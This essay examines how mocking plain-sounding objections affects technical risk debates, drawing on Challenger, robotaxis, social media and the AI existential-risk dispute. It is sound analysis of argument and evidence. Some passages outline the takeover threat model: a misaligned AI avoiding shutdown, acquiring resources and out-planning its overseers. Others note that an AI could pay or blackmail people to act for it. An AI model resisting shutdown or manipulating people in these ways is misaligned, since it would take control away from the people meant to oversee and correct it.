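# How Ridicule of Naive-Sounding Objections Shapes Technical Risk Debates About AI

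## What makes an objection sound naive, and what counts as ridicule

When a company introduces a new technology, people inside and outside the company object that it might fail or do harm. Some of these objections take expertise to state, but others fit in one plain sentence, such as "What if someone crosses the road in the wrong place?", and seem to have an answer so obvious that the engineers must have thought of it already. Engineers, executives and commentators have often responded to these plain objections by joking or by saying that the critic hasn't thought about the matter. This has happened in public debates about self-driving cars, social media and artificial intelligence (AI), and in the AI debate both sides have mocked each other.

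A *naive-sounding objection* is one that needs no technical vocabulary and seems to have an obvious answer, whether or not it has one. A *weak objection* fails when someone examines it, however expert it sounds. A *lay objection* comes from someone outside the field. The three are easy to confuse because outsiders tend to speak plainly and are often wrong, but insiders can raise naive-sounding objections too. One such insider was Allan McDonald, the senior man at the launch site from Thiokol, the company that made the space shuttle's booster rockets. On the night before the shuttle Challenger exploded in January 1986, he argued with managers at NASA, the US space agency, about the cold. He told the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident that he had begun one point with the words "I may be naive". He had supposed that a launch would break the rules if any part of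 the shuttle was outside the temperatures its makers had qualified it for.

McDonald's colleague Roger Boisjoly, an engineer, described the danger in both everyday and technical terms. The booster joints depended on O-rings, elastic seals that had to close a gap within a fraction of a second of ignition. Boisjoly said that using a cold, hardened seal was like shoving a brick into a crack instead of a sponge. In technical terms, he said cold would lengthen the first seal's "actuation time", perhaps until the second seal could no longer take up the pressure. Both versions express the same worry, but only the first sounds naive. The seals failed the next morning, and all seven crew members died.

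Weak objections also come in both plain and technical language. In 1970 a member of the Canadian parliament asked Prime Minister Pierre Trudeau about sending a team to Biafra, in West Africa, in a government jet. Trudeau objected that the jet would have to refuel in the middle of the Atlantic. A Mr Hees, who had bought the plane for the government, replied that it could make the trip with stops on the way, and Hitchcock, in *Why there is no argumentum ad hominem fallacy*, takes Hees to have been right. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, made a weak objection in technical terms. He responded to McDonald's worry by saying that the 40-degree limit (Fahrenheit) applied to "propellant mean bulk temperature", the average temperature of the fuel, which was 55. McDonald called this asinine. Such a large mass of fuel insulates itself, and several hours at 100 below zero would shift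 the average by only a few degrees, so the figure gave no information about the seals.

| | Holds up when examined | Fails when examined |
|---|---|---|
| **Sounds naive** | Cold rubber goes into a crack like a brick, not a sponge. | The plane would have to refuel in the middle of the Atlantic. |
| **Sounds expert** | Cold lengthens the first seal's actuation time, so the second may not pressurise. | Propellant mean bulk temperature is within the requirement, so the cold breaks no limit. |

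### Five ways to answer

Suppose an engineer from a driverless taxi company comes to a public meeting, and a woman asks what the car does when the traffic lights lose power.

The engineer might answer, "It gets out and directs traffic." This is *ridicule*, a response that makes the objection or its author look foolish, whether or not it includes an argument. This answer includes none, and the audience learns nothing about the car.

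Or the engineer might answer that the car treats a junction with dark signals as an all-way stop, waits its turn and crosses, and that the company has tried this at forty junctions. This is a *rebuttal*, which gives a reason why the objection fails. The woman can check that reason, though it may be false or weak. Forty junctions going dark one at a time, for example, are different from a power cut across a city.

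A third answer is that a long power cut would cause trouble, but the company has only a dozen cars and will fix the problem before it has a thousand. An answer that accepts the problem but says it need not be dealt with now is a *deferral*. Whether a deferral is reasonable depends on whether the harm can arrive before the fix does. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021) quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell on a broader habit that Russell calls deflection, in which people grant that a problem is real but argue against working on it, on the grounds that nobody can solve it, that other things matter more, or that it is best not to mention it. Deferral is narrower because it argues only from timing.

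The last two replies are about the woman herself. "Don't you drive a taxi?" *questions the critic's motives*. "And how many cars have you programmed?" *questions the critic's credentials*. Logic textbooks classify both as ad hominem, or argument against the person, and treat them as mistakes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* gives the example of industrialists whose own studies find that their factories' pollution is within legal limits. The studies serve the industrialists' interests but may still be sound. Ordinary people seem to agree with the textbooks. In *The (Un)Reasonableness of Ad Hominem Fallacies*, respondents read personal attacks in scientific, political and domestic discussions and judged them unreasonable.

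Some philosophers are more lenient about ad hominem attacks. Woods, in *Lightening up on the Ad Hominem*, argues that such an attack raises a doubt about whether the other party is arguing in good faith, and that this is not a logical mistake as long as the doubt stays provisional. Hitchcock defends a letter to a newspaper that listed the actress Brigitte Bardot's convictions in French courts for inciting hatred, after she had come to Canada to oppose the seal hunt. He thinks her standing was a fair target because press reports attributed only an appeal to her, with no arguments, and covered it chiefly because she was famous.

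What seems to matter is whether anyone has to take the critic's word for something. The woman at the meeting only asked a question, and the car will do whatever it does at a dark junction no matter who asked. If she had reported seeing one of the company's cars stall for twenty minutes in a blackout, her job would be a reason to ask for the footage. (It would not be a reason to ignore her.)

Speakers mix these replies freely. When a Dutch swimming coach accused the International Olympic Committee of trivialising human rights problems in China, a committee member dismissed the criticism as "fashionable behavior of just a small-time swimming coach". The member ridiculed the coach by questioning both the coach's motive ("fashionable") and credentials ("small-time").

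### When a joke carries an argument

The swimming coach example comes from *Confrontation and Ridicule* (van Laar, 2008), which has the most exact account of what someone does by ridiculing an opinion. On this account, the speaker commits to the view that the opinion is indefensible. The speaker also alters the opinion or moves it to a new setting, commits to the view that the original is as indefensible as the altered version, and invites a laugh. In van Laar's main example, building firms had to wait up to three months because a few bank swallows were nesting on their land, and a Dutch researcher commented, "We really don't have to give way to every house sparrow." Nobody had proposed protecting house sparrows, which are very common. The researcher has in effect asserted that the swallows have no better claim to protection than sparrows, and can't retreat to a subtler position without taking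 the joke back.

Van Laar's definition of ridicule excludes bare contempt, such as calling an opinion ridiculous. That definition is too narrow for public debates about technology, because a mocking label can make a critic look foolish as effectively as a joke can.

The second commitment makes it possible to separate a joke from its argument. One can write down, as a flat statement, what the speaker would have to believe for the joke to be fair, then ask whether that statement is true and whether, if true, it would defeat the objection. Sometimes there is nothing to write down. After Hees corrected him about the jet, Trudeau said it would not need to stop if Hees came along and breathed into the tank. The joke hinted that Hees drank and had no bearing on the aircraft's range. The reductio ad absurdum is at the other extreme, because it shows that a claim really does lead to an absurd conclusion.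 *Appeal to Ridicule* (2018) distinguishes a reductio from an appeal to ridicule on the grounds that only the reductio uses good evidence.

Mulloy's reply to Thiokol on the night before the Challenger launch is hard to classify as ridicule or not. Thiokol's engineers had recommended against launching with the seals below 53 degrees, the coldest they had been on any earlier flight. The press later quoted Mulloy as replying, "My God, Thiokol, when do you want me to launch, next April?" He told the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident that the quotation was out of context. He explained that there was no launch rule on the temperature of the joint, and that Thiokol was proposing one on the eve of a launch, after 24 successful flights without it. With a 53-degree minimum, he said, NASA might not be able to launch until April.

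So the joke contained an argument, but not a good one. The 24 flights gave no evidence about seals colder than 53 degrees, since none had flown that cold. April looks like an exaggeration, because three days before the launch the forecast had been for temperatures in the mid-sixties. The complaint about a last-minute rule was fair as a point about procedure. None of these points, even if true, would show that a cold seal would hold. Mulloy did give a relevant rebuttal that night when he argued that the second seal would hold if the first failed. He was wrong, but this was a claim about the joint, and the engineers could contest it with data.

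A well-known medical satire contains a better argument. In 2003, Smith and Pell published a mock review in the *British Medical Journal* of randomised trials of parachutes, and found none. (A randomised trial assigns people to a treatment or a comparison group by chance.) They were making fun of colleagues who demand a trial of everything and who, in a line that *Evaluating treatments in health care* quotes with approval, "need to come down to earth with a bump". Stated plainly, the argument is that some treatments work so obviously that a trial would add nothing. That is true of parachutes, and it would answer the demand for a trial of any treatment that resembled a parachute.

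Few medical practices work as well as a parachute. *A novel trial methodology to test interventions with very large effect sizes* (Powell, Olivier and Prasad, 2022) reports a check of 822 articles that cited the parachute satire, 35 of which compared a particular medical practice to a parachute. Researchers had already run randomised trials of 22 of those practices, and only 6 were positive. By the paper's figures, a parachute lowers the risk of death by 99.99 percentage points, while the practices with a reported figure lowered the relevant risk by between 11 and 31. The joke's argument was sound for parachutes but mostly failed when doctors applied it to medical practices, and nobody could have learned that from how funny the joke was.

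Van Laar separately sets three conditions for a joke to be fair to the other person: it must not mislead anyone about what the critic said, close the discussion, or shut the critic out as someone unworthy of an answer. An accurate joke can still fail these conditions. During the 2008 US presidential primaries, Hillary Clinton described coming under sniper fire on a visit to Bosnia. The comedian Sinbad, who had been on the trip, said that the only crisis he recalled was whether to "eat here or at the next place". Van Laar thinks Sinbad was presumably right about the facts, but still counts the joke as a fallacy because it excluded Clinton as a serious party to the discussion. That seems harsh on a witness who was contradicting her story from experience, though the conditions do identify a kind of unfairness that a test of truth alone would miss.

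### The three debates

The dispute over self-driving cars is about whether software can drive more safely than people, how it should handle rare situations, and how much proof a company should give the public before using public roads. It involves carmakers, software firms, robotaxi operators, regulators, fire departments, taxi drivers, and residents who did not choose to share their streets with the cars. Many of the objections are about ordinary situations that any driver has met. One of these, that people cross the street in the wrong place, turned out to matter because one developer's software made no allowance for jaywalkers.

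The social media debate is about what platforms such as Facebook do to their users. Critics hold that the platforms spread false news and harm children's health, and that the companies' design choices are partly to blame. The companies have disputed this. Facebook's founder, Mark Zuckerberg, called it a "crazy idea" that false news on the site had swayed an election. Some independent researchers also doubt the critics' claims and suspect a moral panic, meaning public alarm out of proportion to the threat. Parents, psychologists, former employees and legislators have joined the debate too.

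*Existential risk from AI* is the possibility that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. In the second case, people might survive but have no way to change what the machines do. The usual argument starts from superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability in all areas. A mistake in design or training might give such a system goals that its developers didn't intend. Being switched off would prevent it from achieving almost any goal, so a capable system would have a reason to avoid that, and to acquire money, computers or influence along the way. If it could also out-plan the people in charge of it, they might not get a second chance to correct the mistake. Yampolskiy adds that someone might build a dangerous system on purpose, and regards this as the hardest case for a sceptic to answer.

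Sceptics dispute nearly every step of the argument for AI risk. Some think superintelligence is impossible or very far off, and the AI researcher Andrew Ng compared fearing it to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Others hold that an AI would not try to preserve itself unless somebody programmed it to. Still others think the subject draws attention from harm that AI is already doing. Several of the sceptics' objections sound naive, such as "We can always just turn it off". Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, finds major figures in the field on both sides, and criticises a *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". The editorial also questioned motives, arguing that the image of an all-powerful machine helps technology firms attract investment and avoid regulation.

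Yampolskiy, who writes as an advocate of AI safety, has collected terms that sceptics have used for warnings about AI risk and the people who give them, including "AI weenies", "crypto-religious" and "Terminator-like fantasies". In the same paper, Yampolskiy also makes personal criticisms of people on the other side. He attributes some of the sceptics' doubts to their salaries and stock options, objects that people listen to "professional atheists" and web developers in the debate, and jokes that anyone who has seen *Terminator* feels qualified to take part.

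## Arguments for dismissing an objection without examining it

The best argument for dismissing some objections without examining them is that attention is limited. A company that plans to run driverless cars may receive hundreds of objections, most of them weak. Its engineers can't look into every one and still build a car, and the time they spend on weak objections leaves less for good ones.

Whether a company saves money by dismissing objections unexamined depends on costs it can estimate. Suppose it receives 100 objections, of which 5 are good, meaning that they would hold up under examination. Examining an objection takes an engineer a day, costs $1,000 and always gives the right answer. Sixty of the objections sound naive, so the company could save $60,000 by examining only the other 40. But some of the good objections may be among those 60. The table gives the total cost of each policy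 if the company dismisses one good objection and if it dismisses three.

| Cost of missing one good objection | Examine all 100 | Examine none | Examine 40, miss one | Examine 40, miss three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | $100,000 | $25,000 | $45,000 | $55,000 |
| $30,000 | $100,000 | $150,000 | $70,000 | $130,000 |
| $1,000,000 | $100,000 | $5,000,000 | $1,040,000 | $3,040,000 |

If a check costs *c* and a miss costs *m*, examining everything costs 100*c*, examining nothing costs 5*m*, and filtering by how objections sound costs 40*c* + *m* when it misses one good objection. Filtering is cheapest when *m* is between 10*c* and 60*c*, here $10,000 to $60,000. The company should ignore all the objections if a miss costs less than $10,000 and examine them all if it costs more than $60,000.

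If filtering misses three of the five good objections, it is never the cheapest policy. Those three are 60% of the good objections, and 60% of all the objections sound naive, so how an objection sounds gives no information about its quality. The company would do as well on average by picking 40 objections to examine at random.

A real company can also choose something between a full day's work and nothing. A quick look at each of the 60 naive-sounding objections, at $100 apiece, would cost $6,000. If missing the one good objection costs a million dollars, the quick looks are worth the money even with only a 1% chance of catching it.

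When the harm is human extinction, this arithmetic justifies almost any check, so anybody can claim the engineers' attention by naming a large enough disaster. The web developer Maciej Cegłowski made this complaint in *Superintelligence* (2016), the published text of a talk about AI risk, where he wrote that "enormous numbers multiplied by tiny probabilities" were typical of the people he called AI alarmists. The complaint has force against people who would reorganise society around a tiny probability, but less against examining an objection once, because that takes the same effort however large the alleged harm.

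People who dismiss an objection without examining it usually rely on a general reason to expect objections of its kind to fail, and they rarely do calculations like these.

### "The experts must have thought of that"

An engineer who hears a plain question from an outsider may reason as follows.

1. If an outsider can think of an objection, the experts have thought of it too.
2. If the experts thought of it, at least one of them examined it competently.
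3. If they had found a real problem, they would have fixed it or stopped.

Conclusion: the objection needs no further examination.

Cegłowski opens his talk with a famous question about the atomic bomb. In 1945, as American physicists prepared for the first test, somebody asked whether it could set the atmosphere on fire. Cegłowski calls the concern legitimate, because nitrogen nuclei release a lot of energy when forced together hard enough. The physicists needed to know whether the reaction could keep itself going. Their analysis at Los Alamos, the bomb laboratory, found a satisfactory margin of safety. Cegłowski adds that they could trust the result because they understood the laws of nuclear reactions fairly well.

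The Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator run by CERN near Geneva, is a similar case. In 2008 a man in Hawaii sued to stop it, fearing it would create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. CERN could point to physicists who had already analyzed that possibility. In both cases someone could name the check and state its result.

Experts have usually thought of the objection, since that is easy to do. Premise 2, that someone examined it, is less reliable. McDonald assumed that NASA had a temperature rule covering Challenger's booster joints, but it had none. Premise 3, that experts who find a problem will fix it or stop, was false in the same case, since NASA launched the shuttle despite the warning from Thiokol's engineers.

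A larger team can be less likely to check an objection. Suppose that checking takes an expert one day, and that every expert on the team loses ten days if nobody does it. Each would rather leave the job to a colleague. Game theorists call this the volunteer's dilemma. In its symmetric equilibrium, each expert checks with a probability *p* at which checking and not checking lose the same number of days on average. With *n* experts, that means 1 = 10(1 − *p*)^(*n* − 1). On a team of two, each expert checks 90% of the time, and there is a 1% chance that neither does. On a team of ten, each checks only about 23% of the time, and there is a nearly 8% chance that nobody does. A manager can avoid this by assigning the check to one named person.

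Experts who have examined AI risk have reached opposite conclusions. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) point out in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* that Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun, both pioneers of the field, disagree so widely about the danger that at least one group of leading experts must be fundamentally wrong. Saying "the experts have thought of that" therefore doesn't answer an objection unless the speaker also says which experts and what they found.

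### "People always panic about new technology"

This argument is shorter.

1. People usually overestimate the dangers of new technologies.
2. AI is a new technology.

Conclusion: people are probably overestimating the dangers of AI.

In a post comparing AI to coffee, Daniel Jeffries recounted how kings and queens shut down coffee houses as breeding grounds for revolution, and how leaders in parts of the Islamic world attacked the drink on moral grounds. He predicted that people would come to take AI for granted, as they now do coffee. The post had more than 800,000 views when *AI #45*, an issue of a newsletter on AI, collected replies to it.

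Some writers attribute the coffee comparison to LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta. He had used the same kind of argument in June 2023, in a public debate in Toronto on whether AI research poses an existential threat. His examples included Socrates's opposition to writing, the Catholic Church's opposition to the printing press, and early fears about trains. According to Munk Debates' *Munk Dialogue on AI*, LeCun and the researcher Melanie Mitchell opposed the motion, and the researchers Max Tegmark and Yoshua Bengio supported it.

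The blogger Scott Alexander answered the coffee comparison in an essay released in audio as the Astral Codex Ten Podcast's *Desperately Trying To Fathom The Coffeepocalypse Argument* (2024). Nobody doubts that false alarms happen, and one example proves nothing more. Alexander's obvious reply is that people have also worried too little, as they did about tobacco and lead in petrol.

Alexander then considers a more charitable reading, in which the coffee example is meant to remind the listener of many other false alarms. He argues that the speaker would still have to show that false alarms are more common than warnings people wrongly ignored, and that hardly anybody tries. Finding an example by searching for one doesn't show how common false alarms are, because the search would succeed whether they made up 10% or 90% of all warnings.

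Alexander admits that he fell for an argument of the same form from his own side. Stuart Russell likes to tell how the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting energy from atoms less than 24 hours before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Alexander had taken this as a useful warning against being sure that superintelligence is impossible. But it too is a single case that someone picked because it supported their point.

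Many of the replies in *AI #45* were jokes. Johnathan Mannhart mentioned Radithor, a drink that contained radium. Matthew Yglesias wrote that one could post the same thread against people who worried about crack in the 1980s or about the mass marketing of oxycodone. Both replies correctly imply that Jeffries's reasoning would justify dismissing worries about dangerous products as well as safe ones, which defeats the comparison. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent proponent of the view that AI could kill everyone, imagined a parent asking whether a bridge was safe to drive across. He wrote that a good builder would offer the design and the calculations, while a very bad one would compare the question to fear of coffee.

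The usual examples also suffer from *survivorship bias*, the error of judging only from the cases that survived. Writing, printing, trains and coffee are still in everyday use, partly because they turned out to be safe enough. Passenger airships and some pesticides are not, so they don't come to mind. Suppose people raised serious alarms about 50 technologies and were wrong about 30 of them. The 20 dangerous ones have mostly disappeared, so somebody who looks at what is left will conclude that such alarms are almost always false, when only 60% of them were.

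Some technologies succeeded because people listened to the objections. *AI #45* quotes Jason Crawford's figure that about a quarter of the bridges built in the late 1800s collapsed. It also quotes the commentator Davidad, who says the great engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel fiercely opposed mandatory safety standards for bridges. The standards eventually took effect, and engineers kept inventing new kinds of bridges. Modern bridges are therefore poor evidence that people who worry about bridges are wrong.

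History can still help, because a fair count of past alarms would give a *base rate*, or how often claims of a given kind turn out to be true. This provides a starting estimate before one considers the details of a new claim. But someone has to decide which alarms to count. People feared that trains would injure passengers or drive them mad, which is a very different fear from human extinction.

Freethink's *AI doomerism isn't new. Meet the original alarmist* makes a closer comparison, to the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the Victorian writer Samuel Butler. Both warned about machines, and the article counts both as false prophets. That verdict may be premature, because decades without very capable machines do little to test a warning about them.

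Many of the critics whom people now laugh at correctly predicted the effects of what they opposed. Davidad points out that Charles II tried to ban coffee houses in 1675 because they let information flow in ways that enemies of the state could use, and that the Dutch did use them before invading England in 1688. People who rely on writing do memorise less, as Socrates expected, and textile machines did put textile workers out of work. The critics' mistakes were mostly about the size of the harm, or whether the benefits would outweigh it. But the people who now think the benefits were worth the harm grew up after the change, with different values from the people who objected.

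However, this list is as hand-picked as the list of false alarms, and some of its entries count as successes only because they were vague. Coffee houses did shelter plotters, as critics predicted, but the prediction that coffee would destroy society came true only if a change of king counts as destroying it. Still, the list shows that the usual examples can't support premise 1, that people overestimate danger, until someone has checked what the critics actually predicted.

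### "It sounds like science fiction"

LeCun told the Financial Times that fears of AI wiping out the human race were "preposterous" and owed more to science fiction than to reality, according to *AI, domination, and moral character*. Von Wendt (2023), in *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*, sums up Mitchell's similar position in the Toronto debate as "just science fiction", but von Wendt was on the other side and admits to heavy bias. The share of the audience that agreed with the motion fell from 67% before the debate to 64% after it. The voting system had broken down and people voted again by email, so a change that small may mean nothing.

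As an argument for dismissal, the charge needs three premises.

1. The claim that AI could wipe out humanity sounds like science fiction.
2. Claims that sound like science fiction are usually false.
3. Nothing in the detailed case for the claim could outweigh that.

Conclusion: one can dismiss the claim without examining the case for it.

Hardly anyone would deny premise 1. *Formalizing the "AI x-risk is unlikely because it is ridiculous" argument*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes an unusual attempt to defend something like premise 2. Its author leans towards worrying about AI, but suspects that the gut reaction that the risk is ridiculous contains good evidence. The post imagines a sceptic, Bob, and an advocate, Alice. Bob never hears most bad ideas because nobody repeats them, but he does hear the ones that make good stories. So among the ideas he hears, those from science fiction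 are worse than the rest.

Suppose there are 1,000 ideas about the future, of which 100 are good, and science fiction writers use a tenth of the good ideas and a tenth of the bad ones. Bob hears all the good ideas, plus any bad idea that has been in a story. He therefore hears 100 ideas that have appeared in science fiction, of which 10 are good, and 90 that haven't, all of them good. The fact that Bob has heard an idea is usually some evidence that it is good. If the idea has appeared in science fiction, that evidence disappears, but the idea still has a 10% chance of being good, the same as one picked at random from the original 1,000.

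The post gives Bob other reasons. Humans have consumed more and more for about 12,000 years, and extinction would break that trend. Clever theories often fail in ways their authors didn't foresee. Alice gains status or donations if Bob believes her, so he should discount what she tells him.

Readers of the post disagreed about how strong this argument is. One replied that nobody could have learned about extinction from the trend, since a civilisation can go through at most one apocalypse and has no earlier ones to study. Another pointed out that the post's growth curve breaks down in 2047, so taken literally it predicts something unprecedented. A more sympathetic reader thought that the post's critics underrated gut reactions, and compared these critics to people who had once found Marxist arguments for the collapse of capitalism convincing. Two others said that such rules of thumb are fine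 for deciding whether to look into a subject, but that someone who has looked into it should rely mostly on the arguments instead.

We can check that last claim with Bayes' rule, the standard method for revising a probability when evidence comes in. Suppose the 60 naive-sounding objections among the company's 100 sound absurd. Five of the 100 objections are good, but only 1 of those 60 is, so learning that an objection sounds absurd lowers the chance that it is good from 5 in 100 to 1 in 60, or odds of 1 to 59.

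Suppose a competent reviewer then reads the objection and finds no flaw, as happens with 90% of good objections and 10% of weak ones. That result is nine times as likely if the objection is good, so the odds become 9 to 59. Next, engineers run an experiment that reproduces the alleged failure for 80% of good objections and 2% of weak ones. If it reproduces the failure in this case, the odds rise by a factor of 40, to 360 to 59.

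| Chance that the objection is good | It sounds absurd | Nobody knows how it sounds |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1.7% | 5% |
| After a reviewer finds no flaw | 13% | 32% |
| After an experiment reproduces the failure | 86% | 95% |

Sounding absurd counts heavily against an objection at the start, when it cuts the chance to a third, but much less by the end. The argument therefore fails at premise 3, that nothing in the detailed case could outweigh how absurd the objection sounds. However, the table assumes that the reviewer judges an absurd-sounding objection as carefully as any other. A reviewer who has already decided that the objection is silly will count its absurd sound twice.

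How a claim sounds also changes over the years. Fortune (2026) reports that politicians mostly couldn't say AI might cause human extinction without risking their careers, and that the claim was largely absent from the floor of the US Senate. In September 2026, after a warning spread widely online, the magazine took the reactions of Bernie Sanders and Ted Cruz, senators from opposite parties, as signs that this had changed. The evidence had also grown, but anyone who had dismissed the claim purely because respectable people didn't make it would now have to change their mind purely because respectable people did, which is an equally poor reason.

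### "Talking about it distracts from real problems"

Mitchell told the newspaper El País in 2024 that a focus on existential threats "only takes the focus away from things that are really important right now". Swoboda and colleagues collect similar statements, including one from the AI researcher Timnit Gebru and one from the *Nature* editorial on "AI doomsday", and turn them into an explicit argument.

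1. Public discussion of existential risk from AI has four effects: it raises hype and investment; it lets technology executives dominate the policy debate while they ask to regulate themselves; it leads AI companies to steer discussion towards future risks; and it leads politicians to legislate for future AI.
2. If the discussion has these effects, it distracts from the harm that AI does today.

Conclusion: the discussion distracts from the harm that AI does today.

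Swoboda and colleagues doubt most of premise 1. They think the release of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the worry and the growth in generative AI investment, which rose almost eightfold from its 2022 level to $25.2 billion. Executives are prominent in the debate, but they have dominated policy debates in many industries, and tobacco and energy executives did so by downplaying risks. Among politicians, Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed several bills on current problems such as deepfakes but vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest AI models.

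They also question premise 2, since attention to one danger can draw people to others. They cite evidence that interest in AI ethics held steady or grew while talk of extinction increased, and that ethics organisations kept their funding. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because interest in ethics might have grown faster still without the talk of extinction. The paper does concede that *some* distraction is possible. Cleaning bias out of training data, for example, might be a priority for someone worried about present harm and useless against extinction. (One of the authors, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigned in 2023 for a pause in AI development. That is a reason to check the paper's evidence, and the evidence is public.)

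A larger problem is that the warnings might be true even if discussing them distracts from present harm. Ignoring them is justified only if the harm from distraction is greater than the expected harm from being unprepared. That depends on how likely the disaster is, which nobody can judge without examining the warnings. So this argument can affect how much time people spend on AI risk only after an initial examination.

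Cegłowski expresses better than most the worry that studying a speculative danger distracts people from more pressing ones. He imagines the bomb physicists so absorbed in whether they would ignite the atmosphere that they forgot they were also making nuclear weapons. He also quotes John Rich's warning that cholera will kill many of us if "everybody contemplates the infinite instead of fixing the drains". But Rich is warning about everybody doing this, and a city that needs most of its engineers on the drains can still spare a few for stranger problems. At Los Alamos, a few physicists did the atmospheric calculation while the rest of the laboratory carried on with the bomb.

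### Cegłowski's outside view and MIRI's reply

Cegłowski also made a more ambitious case for judging AI warnings by their appearance. He asked his audience to imagine people in funny robes coming to the door and saying that a UFO will visit Earth in two years. You could take the *inside view* and examine their arguments, and after an hour of talking you might be convinced. Or you could take the *outside view* and notice that they wear beads, live in a remote compound and speak in unison. You would then conclude from all your experience that they are a cult, regardless of what they argue.

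He had a personal reason for preferring the outside view. In his twenties he often drove home at night listening to a radio show about conspiracy theories, and he would arrive convinced that a UFO was about to abduct him. He concluded that he was "an incredibly persuadable person". He found support in an older essay by Scott Alexander, who had read a series of crackpot histories and believed each in turn, although they contradicted one another. Someone so easily persuaded has reason not to trust an argument just because he finds it convincing.

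Cegłowski did address the inside view, the case for AI risk itself. He spent about half the talk on objections to it, most of them in the form of jokes. He spent the rest on the believers, accusing them of megalomania and of practising a religion in which programmers build their own god. Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* (2026) recommended the talk almost ten years later.

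Matthew Gray wrote *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* in January 2017 for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which researches how to keep advanced AI safe. He accepts that supporters who look like cranks are some evidence against an idea, but says their appearance should count for little once somebody has heard their arguments. Many people have wrongly believed that they could fly, and anyone who bet against the Wright brothers for that reason would have lost.

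Gray proposes that a useful criticism should work better against false claims than against true ones. You can call someone a clown whether they say that 2 + 2 = 4 or that 2 + 2 = 5, but showing that a statement implies 0 = 1 works only against the false one. Gray suspects that outside-view criticism is closer to name-calling, because it works so well against any claim that is both true and unusual. If the crop scientist Norman Borlaug had predicted that he would save a billion lives, a critic taking the outside view would have rejected the prediction, since almost nobody in history could truthfully make it.

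The test is good, but it doesn't refute the outside view. Robes and beads are more common among people who are wrong about UFOs than among people who are right about things, so they weakly pass the test. It would also have been reasonable to reject Borlaug's prediction on first hearing, but not to keep rejecting it after seeing his wheat.

Cegłowski's point about persuadable people is harder to answer, and it bears on the Bayesian example. The competent reviewer there let only 10% of weak objections through. Suppose that a more persuadable reviewer lets through 60%. This reviewer is only one and a half times as likely to find no flaw in a good objection as in a weak one, so finding none raises the chance that an absurd-sounding objection is good from 1.7% to just 2.5%. For such a reader, the outside view is most of the evidence. Evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's skill in argument,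 such as an experiment, would help. In 2016 Cegłowski thought that AI risk was "completely inaccessible to experiment given our current technology". Gray called the difficulty of testing predictions about advanced AI "a huge problem", and answered that people have to rely more on theory where tests are too dangerous or can't yet be done.

Gray's argument about attention weighs possible losses, much like the argument about the company. People lose very little by starting early if the dangers of AI turn out to be easy to avert, and they lose a lot by starting late if the dangers are hard but possible to avert. This is right but leaves out the chance that early work is wasted because nobody yet knows what the systems will look like.

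The exchange is most productive where Gray treats Cegłowski's jokes as claims. Cegłowski joked that Stephen Hawking, for all his brilliance, couldn't talk his cat into a cat carrier, which implies that a far more intelligent being may have no power over a less intelligent one if it can only talk. Gray replies that people are easier than cats to persuade, hire or blackmail, and that an AI with an internet connection could pay somebody to put the cat in the carrier. Cegłowski also described a brilliant roommate who did nothing but smoke and play *World of Warcraft*, suggesting that great intelligence needn't come with great ambition. Gray partly agrees, and hopes that engineers can build AI with limited aims, but argues that companies make more money from systems that solve a wider range of problems, so unambitious AI won't come about by itself.

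Gray ends by listing five propositions and says that giving up any of them would make him much more sympathetic to Cegłowski. One is that an AI can grow in power without growing in benevolence. Another is that companies have strong economic reasons to build agents that pursue their goals without supervision. The roommate joke is an objection to the proposition about companies, and someone could examine it by looking at what companies build and what their customers pay for.

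## What ridicule does to the people who witness it

Gray answered Cegłowski's jokes in print, but most people who hear a joke about AI risk, or about the people who doubt it, never respond. They learn which opinions get laughed at. Critics of ridicule worry that this changes what bystanders are willing to say, and eventually what scientists choose to study. Psychologists have tested parts of that idea, but their studies involved comedians, bicycle repair and a football manager rather than AI.

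### Watching someone else get mocked

People who have just watched a comedian mock somebody are more likely to go along with other people's bad judgements. Janes and Olson call this "jeer pressure" in *Is It You or Is It Me?* (2010) and describe two experiments on it that they first published in 2000.

In the first, participants watched one of three eight-minute videos of a stand-up comedian. One group heard jokes about another man, such as one about a lonely hearts club that turned him away because it wasn't that desperate. A second heard the same jokes with the comedian as the target, and a third heard jokes with no target. Everyone then rated cartoons on a sheet that already showed scores from "previous participants". Janes and Olson had invented those scores and given the funniest cartoons the lowest ones. The people who had watched the comedian mock another man gave ratings closer to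 the false scores than the other two groups did.

Those who had watched another man being mocked were also more cautious in a game of throwing rings onto a peg. They more often stood very close to the peg, where they could hardly miss, or so far away that nobody could blame them for missing, as people who fear failure tend to do. The other groups stood at a moderate distance.

The second experiment used a video about changing a bicycle tyre. The instructor kept making mistakes, and either he or his assistant joked about them. Again, only the assistant's jokes made viewers more conformist and more afraid of failing. These viewers were also quicker to recognise words like "humiliated" and "mocked" on a screen, which suggests that they were thinking about rejection. Their quicker recognition statistically accounted for their fear of failure but not for their conformity. Janes and Olson suggest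 that people may have conformed just to avoid standing out.

The effects are surprising because the viewers were watching recordings and nobody was going to mock them. But they risked nothing by going along with a wrong score for a cartoon, whereas a scientist deciding whether to speak up about a danger may have a lot to lose either way. The comedian also made fun of a man's unpopularity, not his opinions. One team ran both experiments, and its 2010 account reports which differences were statistically significant but not how large they were or how many people took part.

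The researchers also expected mockery to make viewers less creative, but viewers in all the groups did about equally well at thinking of unusual uses for a brick. A third experiment used gentler jokes in a lesson on writing haiku, and again watching someone mock another person did not reduce creativity. (Watching the teacher mock himself increased it.) So ridicule may leave people with as many odd ideas as before and mainly affect whether they risk voicing them. However, the brick task came last in the first two experiments, so the effect of the video may have worn off by then.

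Conformity can also be useful. Janes and Olson describe an earlier study in which university students received one of three handouts about doing their course reading. Students whose handout had cartoons ridiculing people who skipped the reading did better on a surprise quiz than students who got plain insults or a gentle reminder.

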